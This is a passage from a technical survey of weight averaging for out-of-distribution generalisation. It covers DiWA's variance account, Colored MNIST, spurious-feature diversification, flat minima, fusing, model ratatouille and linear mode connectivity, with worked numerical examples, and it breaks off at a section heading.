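Training constrains a network's predictions near the training examples and leaves them freer elsewhere. Models from different runs should therefore disagree more as test images become less like the training images. In the model soup experiments, for example, the two best runs were half a point apart on ImageNet and four points apart under distribution shift.

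To derive this effect, Ramé and colleagues assume that the network is in the kernel regime. Very wide networks approach this regime, in which training changes the weights so little that the network behaves like a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model built on a kernel K(x, x′), a measure of how similar two inputs are, which here depends only on the initial weights. If X is the set of training inputs, the variance at a test input x is

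var(x) = K(x, x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(x, X)ᵀ.

They also assume that every training input has the same similarity to itself, λ_S, and almost no similarity to any other training input. The matrix K(X, X) is then nearly λ_S times the identity matrix, which gives

var(x) ≈ K(x, x) − (1/λ_S) · Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)².

Suppose that λ_S and K(x, x) are both 1 and that only three training images resemble x at all. If each has a similarity of 0.5 to x, the variance is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If each has a similarity of only 0.1, the variance is 0.97.

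Averaging over the whole test set gives

E[var] ≈ (n_S / 2λ_S) · MMD² + λ_T − (n_S / 2λ_S) · β_T.

Here n_S is the number of training examples, and λ_T and β_T describe similarities within the test set only. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is a distance between the training and test inputs. It is large when inputs resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set. For a given test set, variance therefore increases with its distance from the training set. MMD plays the same role here as the difference between p and q in Ye and colleagues' definition of diversity shift.

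These are strong assumptions. Features hardly change in the kernel regime, but Kumar and colleagues showed that ordinary fine-tuning changes them, sometimes harmfully. Training images of the same class usually resemble each other, and the kernel of a trained network tends to reflect this. Ramé and colleagues outline an upper bound for that case but do not fully prove it. The variance of a Gaussian process normally represents randomness in the initial weights. The proof holds those weights fixed and attributes the same variance to other sources, such as the order of the data, without showing that these sources would produce as much.

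Runs in an ordinary DiWA average share their initial weights and training data, so holding both fixed leaves only the variation that is independent from run to run. This variation equals var minus cov, which is the part of the error that averaging can remove. The formula therefore describes the right quantity, but it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### A test with reversed colours

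Colored MNIST directly tests the prediction about correlation shift. It has three domains, named +90%, +80% and −90% for the correlation between a digit's colour and its label. A network trained on the first two domains learns to use colour in a way that is wrong about nine times out of ten in the third.

Ramé and colleagues used DomainBed's small convolutional network for digits. They selected models on validation images from the training domains, as is usual. They also selected models with the test-domain oracle, because high accuracy on the training domains can be a sign that a model relies on colour.

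| Method | Mean accuracy, usual rule (%) | Mean accuracy, oracle (%) | −90% domain, oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 51.7 | 55.7 | 21.5 |
| Moving average along one run | 50.3 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Ensemble of 20 runs | 51.3 | 51.3 | 9.9 |
| DiWA, greedy selection | 51.4 | 55.7 | 21.5 |
| DiWA, uniform selection | 50.8 | 50.8 | 10.6 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 52.0 | 67.7 | 58.5 |
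| Fishr | 52.0 | 68.8 | 58.9 |

The last two methods change the training objective to favour relations between input and label that hold in every training domain. Their scores come from earlier work.

No form of averaging improved on a single run. The ensemble did as badly as the uniform weight average in the −90% domain, so distance between the weights cannot be the main reason averaging failed. Both combined networks that had learned the same misleading cue, as the bias account predicts.

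The comparison with the other training objectives is less informative. Under the usual selection rule, they also scored only about 10% in the −90% domain, and the average scores of all the methods were within two points of each other. Their large advantage appears only when labelled test images are used for selection. The experiment therefore supports the claim that averaging does not fix correlation shift, but it does not identify a method that would fix it without such images.

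### When runs rely on different cues

Colored MNIST has a single misleading cue, which every run learns, but photographs can contain many, such as background, texture and lighting. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue that averaging helps when different models rely on different misleading cues.

They illustrate this with a classifier for dogs, cows and camels. In training, cows always stand on grass and camels always have brown fur. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, while another uses its shape and fur. The test image is a dog with brown fur, standing on grass.

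| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model using fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Mean of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Averaging two models can correct an error that both make. This can happen when shape features favour the correct class in both models, but other features favour a different wrong class in each. Lin and colleagues looked for such cases in WiSE fine-tuning, which averages pre-trained CLIP with a fine-tuned copy. On all five shifted versions of ImageNet, the averaged model correctly classified a substantial number of images that both original models got wrong.

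Their mathematical model has reliable features, which always indicate the correct class, and spurious ones, which do so only in training. At test time each spurious feature is, with probability p, reassigned to one of three classes at random. Suppose that each of two networks uses two reliable and three spurious features, with none in common, and that p = 0.9. A given spurious feature then points to a given wrong class with probability 0.3. One network alone chooses a wrong class outright when all three of its spurious features point to that class, outvoting the two reliable ones. This happens with probability 2 × 0.3³, or 5.4%. The ensemble has four reliable features, so a wrong class needs at least five of the six spurious ones, with the sixth not pointing to the correct class. The probability of that is about 1.0%. (Both figures leave out ties.)

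To test the idea, Lin and colleagues built MultiColorMNIST, in which every image has 32 coloured patches. In training, each patch's colour matches the digit perfectly, and at test time the correlation falls to 1 − p. Two networks with different initial weights scored 71.1% and 71.8% at p = 0.7, and their ensemble scored 78.6%. At p = 0.9, the networks scored 26.0% and 26.6%, and the ensemble scored 29.3%. With only one coloured patch, ensembling helped little, in line with the failure on Colored MNIST.

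So averaging can help even when spurious correlations break down, provided that the models make different mistakes. Lin and colleagues present this as an alternative to DiWA's theory, which they criticise for addressing only the variance term. The disagreement is partly about definitions. In DiWA's formula, an error that changes from run to run counts as variance whatever caused it, including reliance on a particular spurious cue. Lin and colleagues' account can therefore be read as explaining why the covariance is sometimes low. It also shows that the kind of shift only roughly predicts whether averaging will work.

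Their model also implies that neither network should be much more confident than the other, because the more confident one would dominate the average. This is a problem for WiSE fine-tuning. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned CLIP was right 37% of the time but had an average confidence above 70%. Lin and colleagues reduced this overconfidence with label smoothing, which spreads a little of the target probability over the wrong classes, and Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Averaging with the pre-trained model then gave 64.9% accuracy on the five shifted sets, against 63.0% for ordinary WiSE fine-tuning.

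Much of the gain from the two techniques seems to come from balancing the two models' confidence, because dividing the ordinary fine-tuned weights by a constant before averaging did nearly as well. The techniques also improved the fine-tuned model by itself, from 53.8% to 56.6%, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole gain.

### Why a weight average can beat an ensemble

Weight averaging sometimes does better than ensembling under distribution shift, which we would have no reason to expect if a weight average only approximated an ensemble. On the art domain of OfficeHome, Ramé and colleagues scored 67.3% by averaging the weights from 20 runs and 66.1% by averaging the predictions. With 60 runs, the scores were 67.7% and 66.5%. In the soup experiments, weight averages also did slightly better than ensembles under distribution shift, although the ensembles did better on ImageNet itself.

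The Taylor argument cannot explain such a difference, because it depends on the part that the argument leaves out. To second order,

f_ENS(x) − f_WA(x) ≈ (1/2M) · Σ_m Δ_mᵀ H(x) Δ_m,

where H(x) contains the second derivatives of the prediction with respect to the weights. This quantity can be positive or negative, and a change in a prediction can make it better or worse. Neither method therefore has a general advantage. Over all five DomainBed datasets, weight averaging led by 67.6% to 67.2% when runs started from a linear probe, but trailed by 66.8% to 67.1% when they started from a random classifier. Ramé and colleagues leave the explanation of the difference to future work.

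Lin and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified network in which a featuriser selects features and a classifier weights them. A feature that only one of two models has learned gets a relative weight of 1 in both the ensemble and the weight average. A feature that both have learned gets a weight of 2 in the ensemble, because each model contributes it once. In the weight average it gets a weight of 4, because it counts double in the averaged featuriser and double again in the averaged classifier. Weight averaging therefore emphasises shared features more than ensembling does.

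In their analysis, OOD accuracy rises with a score t. Let N_v and N_s be the numbers of reliable and spurious features that the two models use, added together, and let o_v and o_s be the numbers that they share. Then

t_ENS = [(1 − p) N_s + N_v] / √(N_s + 2o_s)

t_WA = [(1 − p)(N_s + 2o_s) + N_v + 2o_v] / √(N_s + 14o_s).

Suppose each model uses five reliable and 20 spurious features and p = 0.9. If the models share three reliable features and no spurious ones, t is 3.16 for the weight average and 2.21 for the ensemble. If they share five spurious features and no reliable ones, t is 1.43 for the weight average and 1.98 for the ensemble. If they share no features, the two methods make the same predictions.

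This would explain the results under shift if fine-tuned models mostly share reliable features. That seems plausible for copies of one good pre-trained network, but it is an additional assumption. The explanation also depends on being able to average the weights. When Ramé and colleagues started the OfficeHome runs from different classifiers, the ensemble of 20 improved to 67.5% while the weight average fell to 65.0%.

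### Flat minima

Before DiWA, the usual explanation concerned the shape of the loss around the final weights. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly increase the loss. Averaging tends to find flatter minima than ordinary training does, and *SWAD* attributes its OOD gains to this. Its theoretical argument is an upper bound which, in simplified form, is

test error ≤ ½ · (divergence between domains) + (worst training loss within distance γ of the weights) + (a complexity term).

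A flatter minimum has a lower worst-case loss nearby, which lowers the bound.

Ramé and colleagues point out that flatness and the divergence between domains appear in separate terms of the bound. A flatter minimum lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is large, small or absent, so the bound doesn't explain why averaging would help more OOD than ID.

Their experimental objection relies on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which seeks flat minima directly by training against the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights. If flatness were the whole explanation, SAM should do about as well as averaging, and using both should do better still. *SWAD* reports these DomainBed results:

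| Method | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean of all five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| SWAD | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 69.6 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 64.5 |
| SWAD and SAM | 78.5 | 69.9 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 65.5 |

On average, SAM gains 1.2 points over plain fine-tuning, SWAD gains 3.6, and combining them does worse than SWAD alone. These averages exaggerate the contrast between the methods, because about two-thirds of the combination's deficit comes from TerraIncognita, where SAM alone also does worse than plain fine-tuning. On the three other datasets shown, SAM alone improves on plain fine-tuning by about two to three and a half points. Flatness may therefore help, but it cannot explain the whole pattern.

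*SWAD* reports that stochastic weight averaging found flatter minima than SAM, which could explain why averaging generalises better. However, Ramé and colleagues measured curvature on OfficeHome and found that SAM's minima were at least comparable in flatness to those of a moving average, on both the training and test domains. The moving average was still more accurate on the test domain. Combining the two methods produced flatter minima than either alone, but was no more accurate than the moving average. This last result is hard to explain by flatness alone, regardless of which method finds flatter minima by itself.

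Under the ensembling account, this may be because checkpoints from a SAM run made more similar errors than checkpoints from an ordinary run, which would increase the covariance. When Ramé and colleagues used SAM for all 20 DiWA runs on OfficeHome, accuracy on art fell from 67.3% to 66.7%, a drop two to three times the reported variation between repetitions. SAM had raised the accuracy of a single run from 62.9% to 63.5%, but that gain is small enough to be chance.

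In *Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Few-Shot Domain Adaptation*, Xu (2023) reports that combining weight averaging with SAM improved OOD accuracy on digit datasets, VLCS and PACS. The combination also helped when the model was trained further on a few labelled examples from the new domain. These findings may not hold in other settings.

### Evidence from 2025

If averaging works by reducing variance, it should bring smaller gains where there is less variance to remove. Results on in-distribution data fit this. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* reports that averaging checkpoints slightly but consistently improved validation scores on all the training tasks it covers. The benefit was considerable early in training and shrank towards the end.

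*A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Averaging the weights from the last five epochs generally improved on the best individual checkpoint, and the improvement tended to be larger for networks with a wider gap between training and test performance. This may mean that averaging reduces overfitting, the tendency to learn accidental details of the training set. Sensitivity to such details is one source of variance, so the result is compatible with DiWA's account, but the experiment did not test it under distribution shift.

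Lee and Ngo (2025), in *On Defining Neural Averaging*, take a different approach and describe a uniform soup as the result of an optimisation procedure. Start from any weights w₀ and take one step towards each fine-tuned model in turn:

w_i = w_{i−1} − (1/i) · (w_{i−1} − θ_i).

After M steps, w_M is exactly the mean of θ₁, …, θ_M. Step i is a gradient descent step on half the squared distance to θᵢ, with a learning rate of 1/i. One can therefore use a more elaborate optimiser or go through the models several times. Lee and Ngo report that some of these variants are more accurate than soups, especially out of distribution.

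The reformulation minimises the distance between weights and involves no images, so it does not itself explain why the mean classifies images well. Lee and Ngo write that it remains unclear why linear averaging works. They expect averaging to work when the models come from a single region where the loss is roughly bowl-shaped, and to do worse when the models come from several distant regions.

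## Starting the runs from models trained on other tasks

Every run in a model soup starts from the same weights, and therefore the same features, which limits how much the final models can differ. More extreme hyperparameters make the models more varied but may make the averaged model perform worse, as in DiWA's experiments.

*A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* contains ten networks pre-trained separately on ImageNet and 240 copies fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 with widely varying settings. Fine-tuning moved the copies an average distance of about 325 from their own pre-trained network, while the pre-trained networks were about 2,750 apart. Averaging copies that differed only in their random seed sometimes improved on the best copy, but averaging across other settings, such as the learning rate or the optimiser, almost always did worse than the best copy. These tests were all in-distribution,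 where averaging has less benefit.

Separately pre-trained networks differ much more, but simply averaging them is unlikely to work. A compromise is to use copies of one pre-trained network that have already been trained on other tasks, which gives them different features despite their common origin.

### Averaging before or after the target task

Let Train(θ, T) be the weights from fine-tuning θ on task T. The pre-trained weights are θ₀, the target task is T, and the auxiliary tasks are T₁, T₂ and so on. Run m uses auxiliary task T_i(m).

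| Method | Final weights | When averaging happens |
|---|---|---|
| Model soup | (1/M) · Σ_m Train(θ₀, T) | after the target task |
| Inter-training | Train(Train(θ₀, T_i), T) | never |
| Fusing | Train(Σ_i λ_i · Train(θ₀, T_i), T) | before the target task |
| Model ratatouille | (1/M) · Σ_m Train(Train(θ₀, T_i(m)), T) | after the target task |

Fusing and ratatouille can use the same auxiliary models, and in one simple case they give the same result. Suppose a model has a single weight, its best value on the target task is 0, and each training step halves it. Two auxiliary models start at 8 and 4. Ratatouille trains each for two steps, reaching 2 and 1, and averages them to get 1.5. Fusing averages them first, to get 6, and also reaches 1.5 after two steps. The results match for any quadratic loss, as long as the runs use the same settings. For real networks, it matters whether averaging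 comes before or after fine-tuning, because their loss surfaces are more complicated and runs from different starts can learn different things from the same data. Ramé and colleagues argue that fusing averages too early and loses most of the diversity before it can help on the target task.

Fusing also has an advantage over ratatouille, because training continues after averaging and can repair errors that averaging introduced, whereas ratatouille uses the average as the final model.

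### When an auxiliary task helps

Inter-training comes from research on language. In *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) fine-tuned each of three pre-trained language networks (BERT, GPT and ELMo) on an intermediate task with plenty of labelled data, and then on a target task. The targets were the nine tasks of GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding.

The largest gain for BERT was on RTE, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, which has 2,500 training examples. MNLI is nearly the same task and has 393,000. Training on MNLI first raised BERT's test accuracy on RTE from 70.1% to 80.1%. It also made fine-tuning more reliable. With training sets of at most 5,000 examples, some runs perform close to random guessing. Inter-training reduced the number of such runs from five in 20 to one on a sentiment task, and from two to none on a sentence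 similarity task.

Other combinations lowered scores. On CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, all four intermediate tasks reduced BERT's validation score, from 62.1 to between 52.4 and 59.8. One of the four, detecting sentences with swapped words, lowered BERT's average over GLUE from 80.8 to 77.4 but raised GPT's from 75.4 to 76.6. Phang and colleagues suggest that GPT gained because its pre-training, unlike BERT's, included no classification. The value of an intermediate task therefore depends on the network as well as the target task.

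*Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (2020) studied the question on a larger scale with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Intermediate tasks that require complex reasoning tended to work best. Networks that did well on the target tasks also tended to do well on tests resembling the pre-training objective. This suggests that some intermediate tasks hurt performance because the network forgets what it learned in pre-training.

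### Fusing several auxiliary models

Inter-training requires choosing an auxiliary task, and a bad choice can give worse results than no inter-training. In *Fusing finetuned models for better pretraining*, Choshen, Venezian and colleagues (2022) proposed avoiding the choice by averaging all available models with equal coefficients. They tested this on a small version of T5, another language network, with 30 datasets in three families: general language tasks, natural language inference (NLI, which includes MNLI and RTE) and Twitter posts. The target dataset was never among the auxiliary ones. For inter-training, they used the model trained on the largest auxiliary dataset.

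| Start for the target run | General targets (%) | NLI targets (%) | Twitter targets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained T5 | 63.81 | 67.66 | 55.73 |
| Inter-training, general | 72.76 | 70.29 | 56.39 |
| Inter-training, NLI | 71.18 | 71.11 | 56.36 |
| Inter-training, Twitter | 69.67 | 67.38 | 57.18 |
| Fusing, general | 68.12 | 67.95 | 54.71 |
| Fusing, NLI | 68.96 | 70.65 | 54.54 |
| Fusing, Twitter | 64.17 | 66.74 | 52.86 |

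Fusing beat plain pre-training in five of the nine comparisons and lost in all three with Twitter targets. The table therefore does not support the paper's description of fusing as consistently better. Inter-training did better than fusing in all nine, so one well-chosen auxiliary model was a better starting point than the average of all of them.

Fusing worked better with selected models. When Choshen and colleagues fused pairs of models, the result was a better starting point than the worse of the two in all but one case, and often better than both. The best starting point in these experiments came from fusing two models that were good starting points individually, so someone still has to choose which models to fuse.

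Fusing was also less sensitive to training settings. With weight decay, inter-training's gain over plain pre-training on the general datasets fell from nearly nine points to 0.1, while fusing still gained 3.5. Choshen and colleagues suspect that weight decay didn't match how T5 was pre-trained, because the effect was smaller in early trials with BERT, which was pre-trained with weight decay.

### Model ratatouille step by step

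Ratatouille keeps all the auxiliary models and starts separate fine-tuning runs on the target task from each one. For example, the target task could be OfficeHome, with art as the held-out domain.

1. Download the ResNet-50 featuriser pre-trained on ImageNet.
2. Fine-tune one copy on each of the other DomainBed datasets: PACS, VLCS, TerraIncognita and DomainNet. Each copy trains on all the domains of its dataset. The original featuriser counts as a fifth auxiliary model, with ImageNet as its task.
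3. Train a linear probe for OfficeHome's 65 classes on the features of the original model. Discard the auxiliary classifiers and attach a copy of this probe to all five featurisers.
4. Fine-tune on OfficeHome's clipart, product images and real photos 20 times, four times from each featuriser, drawing hyperparameters and keeping checkpoints as in DiWA.
5. Average the checkpoints, with uniform or greedy selection.

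The shared probe gives all 20 runs the same initial classifier, but that classifier fits only the original features exactly, and an auxiliary featuriser produces somewhat different ones. Runs that start from a model trained on one of the four auxiliary datasets therefore freeze the featuriser for the first 200 of their 5,000 steps while the classifier adapts. This is a shorter version of Kumar and colleagues' remedy for feature distortion.

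Including a run that starts from the plain ImageNet weights helps preserve general knowledge that auxiliary training may have erased. Ramé and colleagues compare this to WiSE fine-tuning, although their method fine-tunes the pre-trained weights on the target task before averaging, while WiSE fine-tuning averages them in unchanged.

Leaving OfficeHome out of the auxiliary tasks keeps its test images out of training. However, PACS includes labelled artworks and DomainNet includes labelled paintings, so some of the runs start from networks already trained on images similar in style to the held-out domain. An ordinary soup doesn't have this advantage, so a gain over it may not come from diversity.

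### What the ablations show

In an ablation, Ramé and colleagues varied the number of auxiliary tasks from one to five while always averaging 20 models. With one task, all 20 runs started from the same auxiliary model, and with two tasks, ten runs started from each. Expected OOD accuracy rose with the number of tasks. This fits the idea that varied starts help, but adding tasks also brings more labelled data into the average and raises the chance that one of the tasks is relevant.

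The relevance of the auxiliary task matters on TerraIncognita, whose camera-trap photographs resemble nothing in the other four datasets. Inter-training there was nearly four points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. Ratatouille avoided this loss and scored 51.8%, slightly above the 51.4% of an ordinary soup. It reached 52.9% when the varied, unrelated auxiliary datasets were replaced with a single closely related one, iWildCam, which also consists of camera-trap photographs.

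Ratatouille might also do better simply because its models have trained for longer. To check this, Ramé and colleagues extended the target runs on OfficeHome, with art held out. Ordinary soups did not catch up with ratatouille at any length tested. Ratatouille's lead shrank when the target runs became very long, presumably because the starting point then had less influence. DomainBed's standard 5,000 steps were close to the best length. The test rules out extra steps on the target data as the explanation, but the extra data from the other tasks could still explain the lead.

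Averaging more target runs improved accuracy, as it does for soups, but five runs were enough for a clear gain over a soup. Five runs, one from each starting point, already include all the auxiliary tasks.

Another variant, robust ratatouille, starts each fine-tuning run from a moving average of the weights along an auxiliary run. The moving average raised mean DomainBed accuracy from 65.6% to 66.1% for inter-training, but only from 68.1% to 68.2% for uniform ratatouille. Averaging the fine-tuned models at the end probably removes much of the noise that the moving average would have removed earlier.

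None of these experiments isolates the effect of averaging weights after fine-tuning rather than before it, which is the main difference between ratatouille and fusing. In the DomainBed comparison, fusing starts each of 20 runs from a different random mixture of the five featurisers, but keeps only the run with the best validation accuracy. Its mean accuracy was 65.8%, against 68.1% for uniform ratatouille. However, averaging 20 ordinary runs is two points better than selecting one, so averaging instead of selecting could explain most of the gap. A fairer test would average the weights of all 20 fused runs.

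### The error formula with several starts

The formula for a weight average's expected error assumes that the runs are identically distributed. Runs that start from a model trained on PACS and runs that start from one trained on DomainNet will not make the same predictions on average, so fixing each run's auxiliary task in advance breaks this assumption. Numbering the 20 runs in random order, as with the checkpoints of a single run, restores it, because every run then has the same chance of having started from any of the five models.

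To see what changes, split the prediction of run m, which started from auxiliary model i, into three parts:

f_m(x) = f̄(x) + a_i(x) + e_m(x).

Here f̄ is the mean prediction over all five starts, a_i is the typical departure from that mean for runs from start i, and e_m is the departure specific to the individual run. The five values of a_i sum to zero by definition. Since ratatouille uses four runs from each start, the a_i cancel exactly in the mean prediction, leaving only the e_m for averaging to reduce.

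The same error can therefore appear in different terms of the formula. Suppose a featuriser handles brush strokes badly, and every run that starts from it inherits the fault. If we always start every run from this featuriser, the error is bias. If we pick one featuriser at random and start all the runs from it, the error is covariance, because the runs share it. Averaging doesn't reduce the error in either case. If the runs start from different featurisers, the error becomes part of the variance, which averaging reduces.

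Changing the starts also changes the bias, which can become smaller or larger. The bias of the average is the mean of the biases from the separate starts. Suppose that on some test image the bias is 0.3 for runs from plain ImageNet and 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 for runs from the other four models. The mean is 0.2, so squared bias falls from 0.09 in an ordinary soup to 0.04 in ratatouille. With less suitable auxiliary tasks, the other four biases might be 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, which would give a mean of 0.4 and a squared bias of 0.16.

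As before, this carries over from averaged predictions to averaged weights only if the runs end close together, which different starts make less likely.

### Varying the start without labels

Auxiliary models can also be trained on images without labels. *Self-Soupervision* (Fuller, Green and Shelhamer, 2026) does this by replacing the auxiliary tasks with self-supervised learning, using four algorithms. MAE hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in. MoCoV3 trains it to match two altered versions of the same image among versions of other images. MMCR and LeJEPA also train it to give altered versions of an image similar features, while keeping features varied across images.

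Fuller and colleagues began with a vision transformer pre-trained with MAE on ImageNet. They trained one copy with each algorithm for five more epochs on the same images. They then fine-tuned each copy on labelled ImageNet with four different learning rates and averaged the 16 resulting models into what they call a Self-Soup. As a control, they averaged runs that all started from the same self-supervised copy. ImageNet-C and LAION-C are test sets of artificially corrupted images.

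| Uniform average | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | LAION-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soup | 79.12 | 30.91 | 22.05 |
| Runs from one self-supervised copy | 79.21 | 31.44 | 21.50 |
| Self-Soup, runs from four copies | 79.09 | 32.34 | 22.92 |

This experiment supports the diversity explanation more directly than the DomainBed ablations, because the additional training used no new images. Varying the starting model made no difference on ImageNet but added about a point on corrupted images. Some of this gain may come from averaging more models, since the control includes only the runs that started from one self-supervised copy.

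Fuller and colleagues also made a ratatouille from four labelled datasets of flowers, pets, objects and scenes, again with 16 runs on ImageNet. It scored 79.05% on ImageNet and 22.89% on LAION-C, almost the same as the Self-Soup, so labelled auxiliary data brought no extra benefit in this setting. It might help more when the target dataset is small, as most of DomainBed's are.

Training on unlabelled images from the shifted distribution gave much larger gains. Fuller and colleagues ran the self-supervised stage on half of ImageNet-C, fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet, and tested on the other half of ImageNet-C. This Self-Soup reached 35.7% accuracy, against 32.4% for the one that had seen only ordinary images. The control with a single self-supervised start reached 35.1%, so most of the improvement came from the images rather than from varied starts. On LAION-C, varied starts contributed more,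 with the Self-Soup scoring 29.5% and the control 27.4%. The DomainBed protocol does not allow the use of such images.

*LT-Soups* (2025) instead varies the members' training data, for datasets in which a few classes have most of the examples. Each model trains on a subset with a different degree of imbalance, so some learn more about common classes and others about rare ones. The method then averages the models and retrains only the classifier on the full dataset. As in fusing, this last stage of training can correct the average.

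### The cost of recycling

Ramé and colleagues state that ratatouille takes no more compute to train than an ordinary hyperparameter search if the auxiliary models are already available online. The models they needed for their own experiments were not available, so they had to train them. For OfficeHome, the 20 target runs process 9.6 million images, counting repeats (5,000 steps with 32 images from each of three domains). One run of standard length on each of the four auxiliary datasets would process another 4.8 million, more than half of them for DomainNet. Someone starting with only the pre-trained network would therefore need about 50% more training. With only five target runs, the auxiliary training would take twice as much compute as the target runs.

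The auxiliary models do not depend on the target task, so anyone with many target tasks can reuse one set for all of them, which keeps the extra computation small. Ramé and colleagues imagine a community that shares fine-tuned networks much as programmers share open-source code. Contributors would publish only weights, so their data could stay private.

Public models are harder to reuse than a set made for the purpose. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* notes that their documentation is often scarce, so it can be hard to tell which of them share a pre-trained ancestor. The paper also tested an automatic method for working out which networks descend from which. The method's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false links, was 82% on successive checkpoints of single runs, but 9% or lower when the descendants differed in seed, learning rate, classifier or optimiser. Fine-tuned copies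 stay close to their pre-trained ancestor, so comparing distances may be a simpler way to find it.

Evidence from language models also suggests caution. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 1,000 LoRAs (compact sets of changes to a model's weights) that users had made for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. Merging them with coefficients tuned on data for the target task improved on the original model, but offered little benefit over training a new LoRA on the same data. Merging did help when the pool contained highly relevant LoRAs.

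Liu and colleagues merged the LoRAs directly instead of fine-tuning from each one, so their result does not rule out a gain from ratatouille with public models. But like the TerraIncognita experiments, it indicates that a large or varied supply of models is not enough if none of them suits the target.

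## When models from different starting points can be averaged

Model ratatouille works only if averaging the weights of models fine-tuned from different starting points produces a good network. This is likely, but not guaranteed, when the starting points all derive from the same pre-trained model. The fine-tuned models must be linearly mode connected, meaning that networks on the straight line between their weights stay accurate.

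### What counts as connected

For two sets of weights θ_a and θ_b, the point (1 − λ)θ_a + λθ_b moves from the first to the second as λ goes from 0 to 1, and λ = 0.5 gives the plain average. In the ratatouille paper, Ramé and colleagues call the pair connected if, for every λ,

acc((1 − λ)θ_a + λθ_b) ≳ (1 − λ) · acc(θ_a) + λ · acc(θ_b).

Here acc is test accuracy, and ≳ allows very small shortfalls. The accuracy of the network with interpolated weights must be at least about as high as the interpolation of the two networks' accuracies.

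Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, had used a looser condition. They compute the error barrier,

barrier = max_λ err((1 − λ)θ_a + λθ_b) − ½ · [err(θ_a) + err(θ_b)],

from 30 evenly spaced values of λ, and treat a barrier under two percentage points as no barrier. (*Model Ratatouille* describes this margin as relative to the worse of the two models, but Frankle and colleagues subtract the mean error of both.)

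Three made-up pairs show the difference. In each, one model has 70% accuracy and the other 68%.

| Accuracy (%) at λ = | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolated accuracy | 70.0 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| Pair A | 70.0 | 70.8 | 71.1 | 70.2 | 68.0 |
| Pair B | 70.0 | 68.4 | 67.5 | 67.6 | 68.0 |
| Pair C | 70.0 | 61.0 | 48.0 | 59.0 | 68.0 |

Pair A passes both tests, and its average beats both members. Pair C fails both, with a barrier of 52 − 31 = 21 points. Pair B fails the strict test because its midpoint is 1.5 points below the interpolated accuracy. Its barrier is also 1.5 points, so Frankle and colleagues would call it connected, but averaging pair B would still be a mistake because the result is worse than either model.

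Ramé and colleagues describe their condition as the more restrictive. That is true when the two models are about equally accurate, as they were in Frankle and colleagues' experiments. If one model has 70% accuracy and the other 60%, the barrier is at least five points however good the networks in between are, because the line includes the worse model, which is five points below the pair's average. Ramé and colleagues' condition suits such unequal pairs better, but it is also lenient, since a midpoint with 66% accuracy would pass despite being four points below the better model.

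### Runs with a common start

Ramé and colleagues set out four claims about which pairs are connected, in order of how much the models differ:

1. two checkpoints from one fine-tuning run;
2. two separate runs on the target task from the same pre-trained weights;
3. two featurisers fine-tuned on different auxiliary tasks, each combined with the same classifier for the target task;
4. two runs on the target task that start from those two featurisers.

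Stochastic weight averaging relies on checkpoints being connected, and model soups rely on runs being connected. Fusing needs the auxiliary featurisers to be connected. Ratatouille needs target runs from different starting points to be connected, a condition that Ramé and colleagues say nobody had proposed before.

Starting from the same random weights does not guarantee that two trained models can be averaged. Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of each randomly initialised network on the same images, with different data orders and augmentations, then interpolated between the copies' weights. Only a small network for handwritten digits stayed accurate throughout the interpolation. For the larger networks, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

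Frankle and colleagues then trained a single network for k steps before copying it. The barrier shrank as k grew. It disappeared when k reached 2,000 steps, or 3% of training, for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 18 epochs, or 20%, for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On two of the smaller networks, the results did not change when they gave every pair of copies a full training run after the split, so the pattern there did not arise because later copies had less time to drift apart. Early training evidently determines which region a network will end up in.

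Pre-training could play the same role for fine-tuning, even though the data change afterwards. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) tested this on chest X-rays and on photos, clipart and quick drawings from DomainNet. There was no barrier between two runs fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights, and some networks on the line between them did slightly better than both ends. Runs from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when they started from the same random weights.

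For the three DomainNet tasks, Neyshabur and colleagues also estimated the size of the basin around each pair of fine-tuned models. They define a basin as a convex set of weights where the error stays nearly constant and outside which it rises. Within each basin, the error rate differed from its mean by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points on average.

Closeness is only part of the explanation. On the DomainNet tasks, two runs from random weights ended about four times as far apart as two fine-tuned runs. On the X-rays, the distances were much more similar, at 255 for the runs from random weights and 200 for the fine-tuned runs, but the runs from random weights still had a barrier between them. There was even a small barrier between the best and final checkpoints of a single run from random weights, but not of a single fine-tuned run, so the claim about checkpoints seems safer for fine-tuning than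 for training from scratch.

### Fine-tuned text models that are not connected

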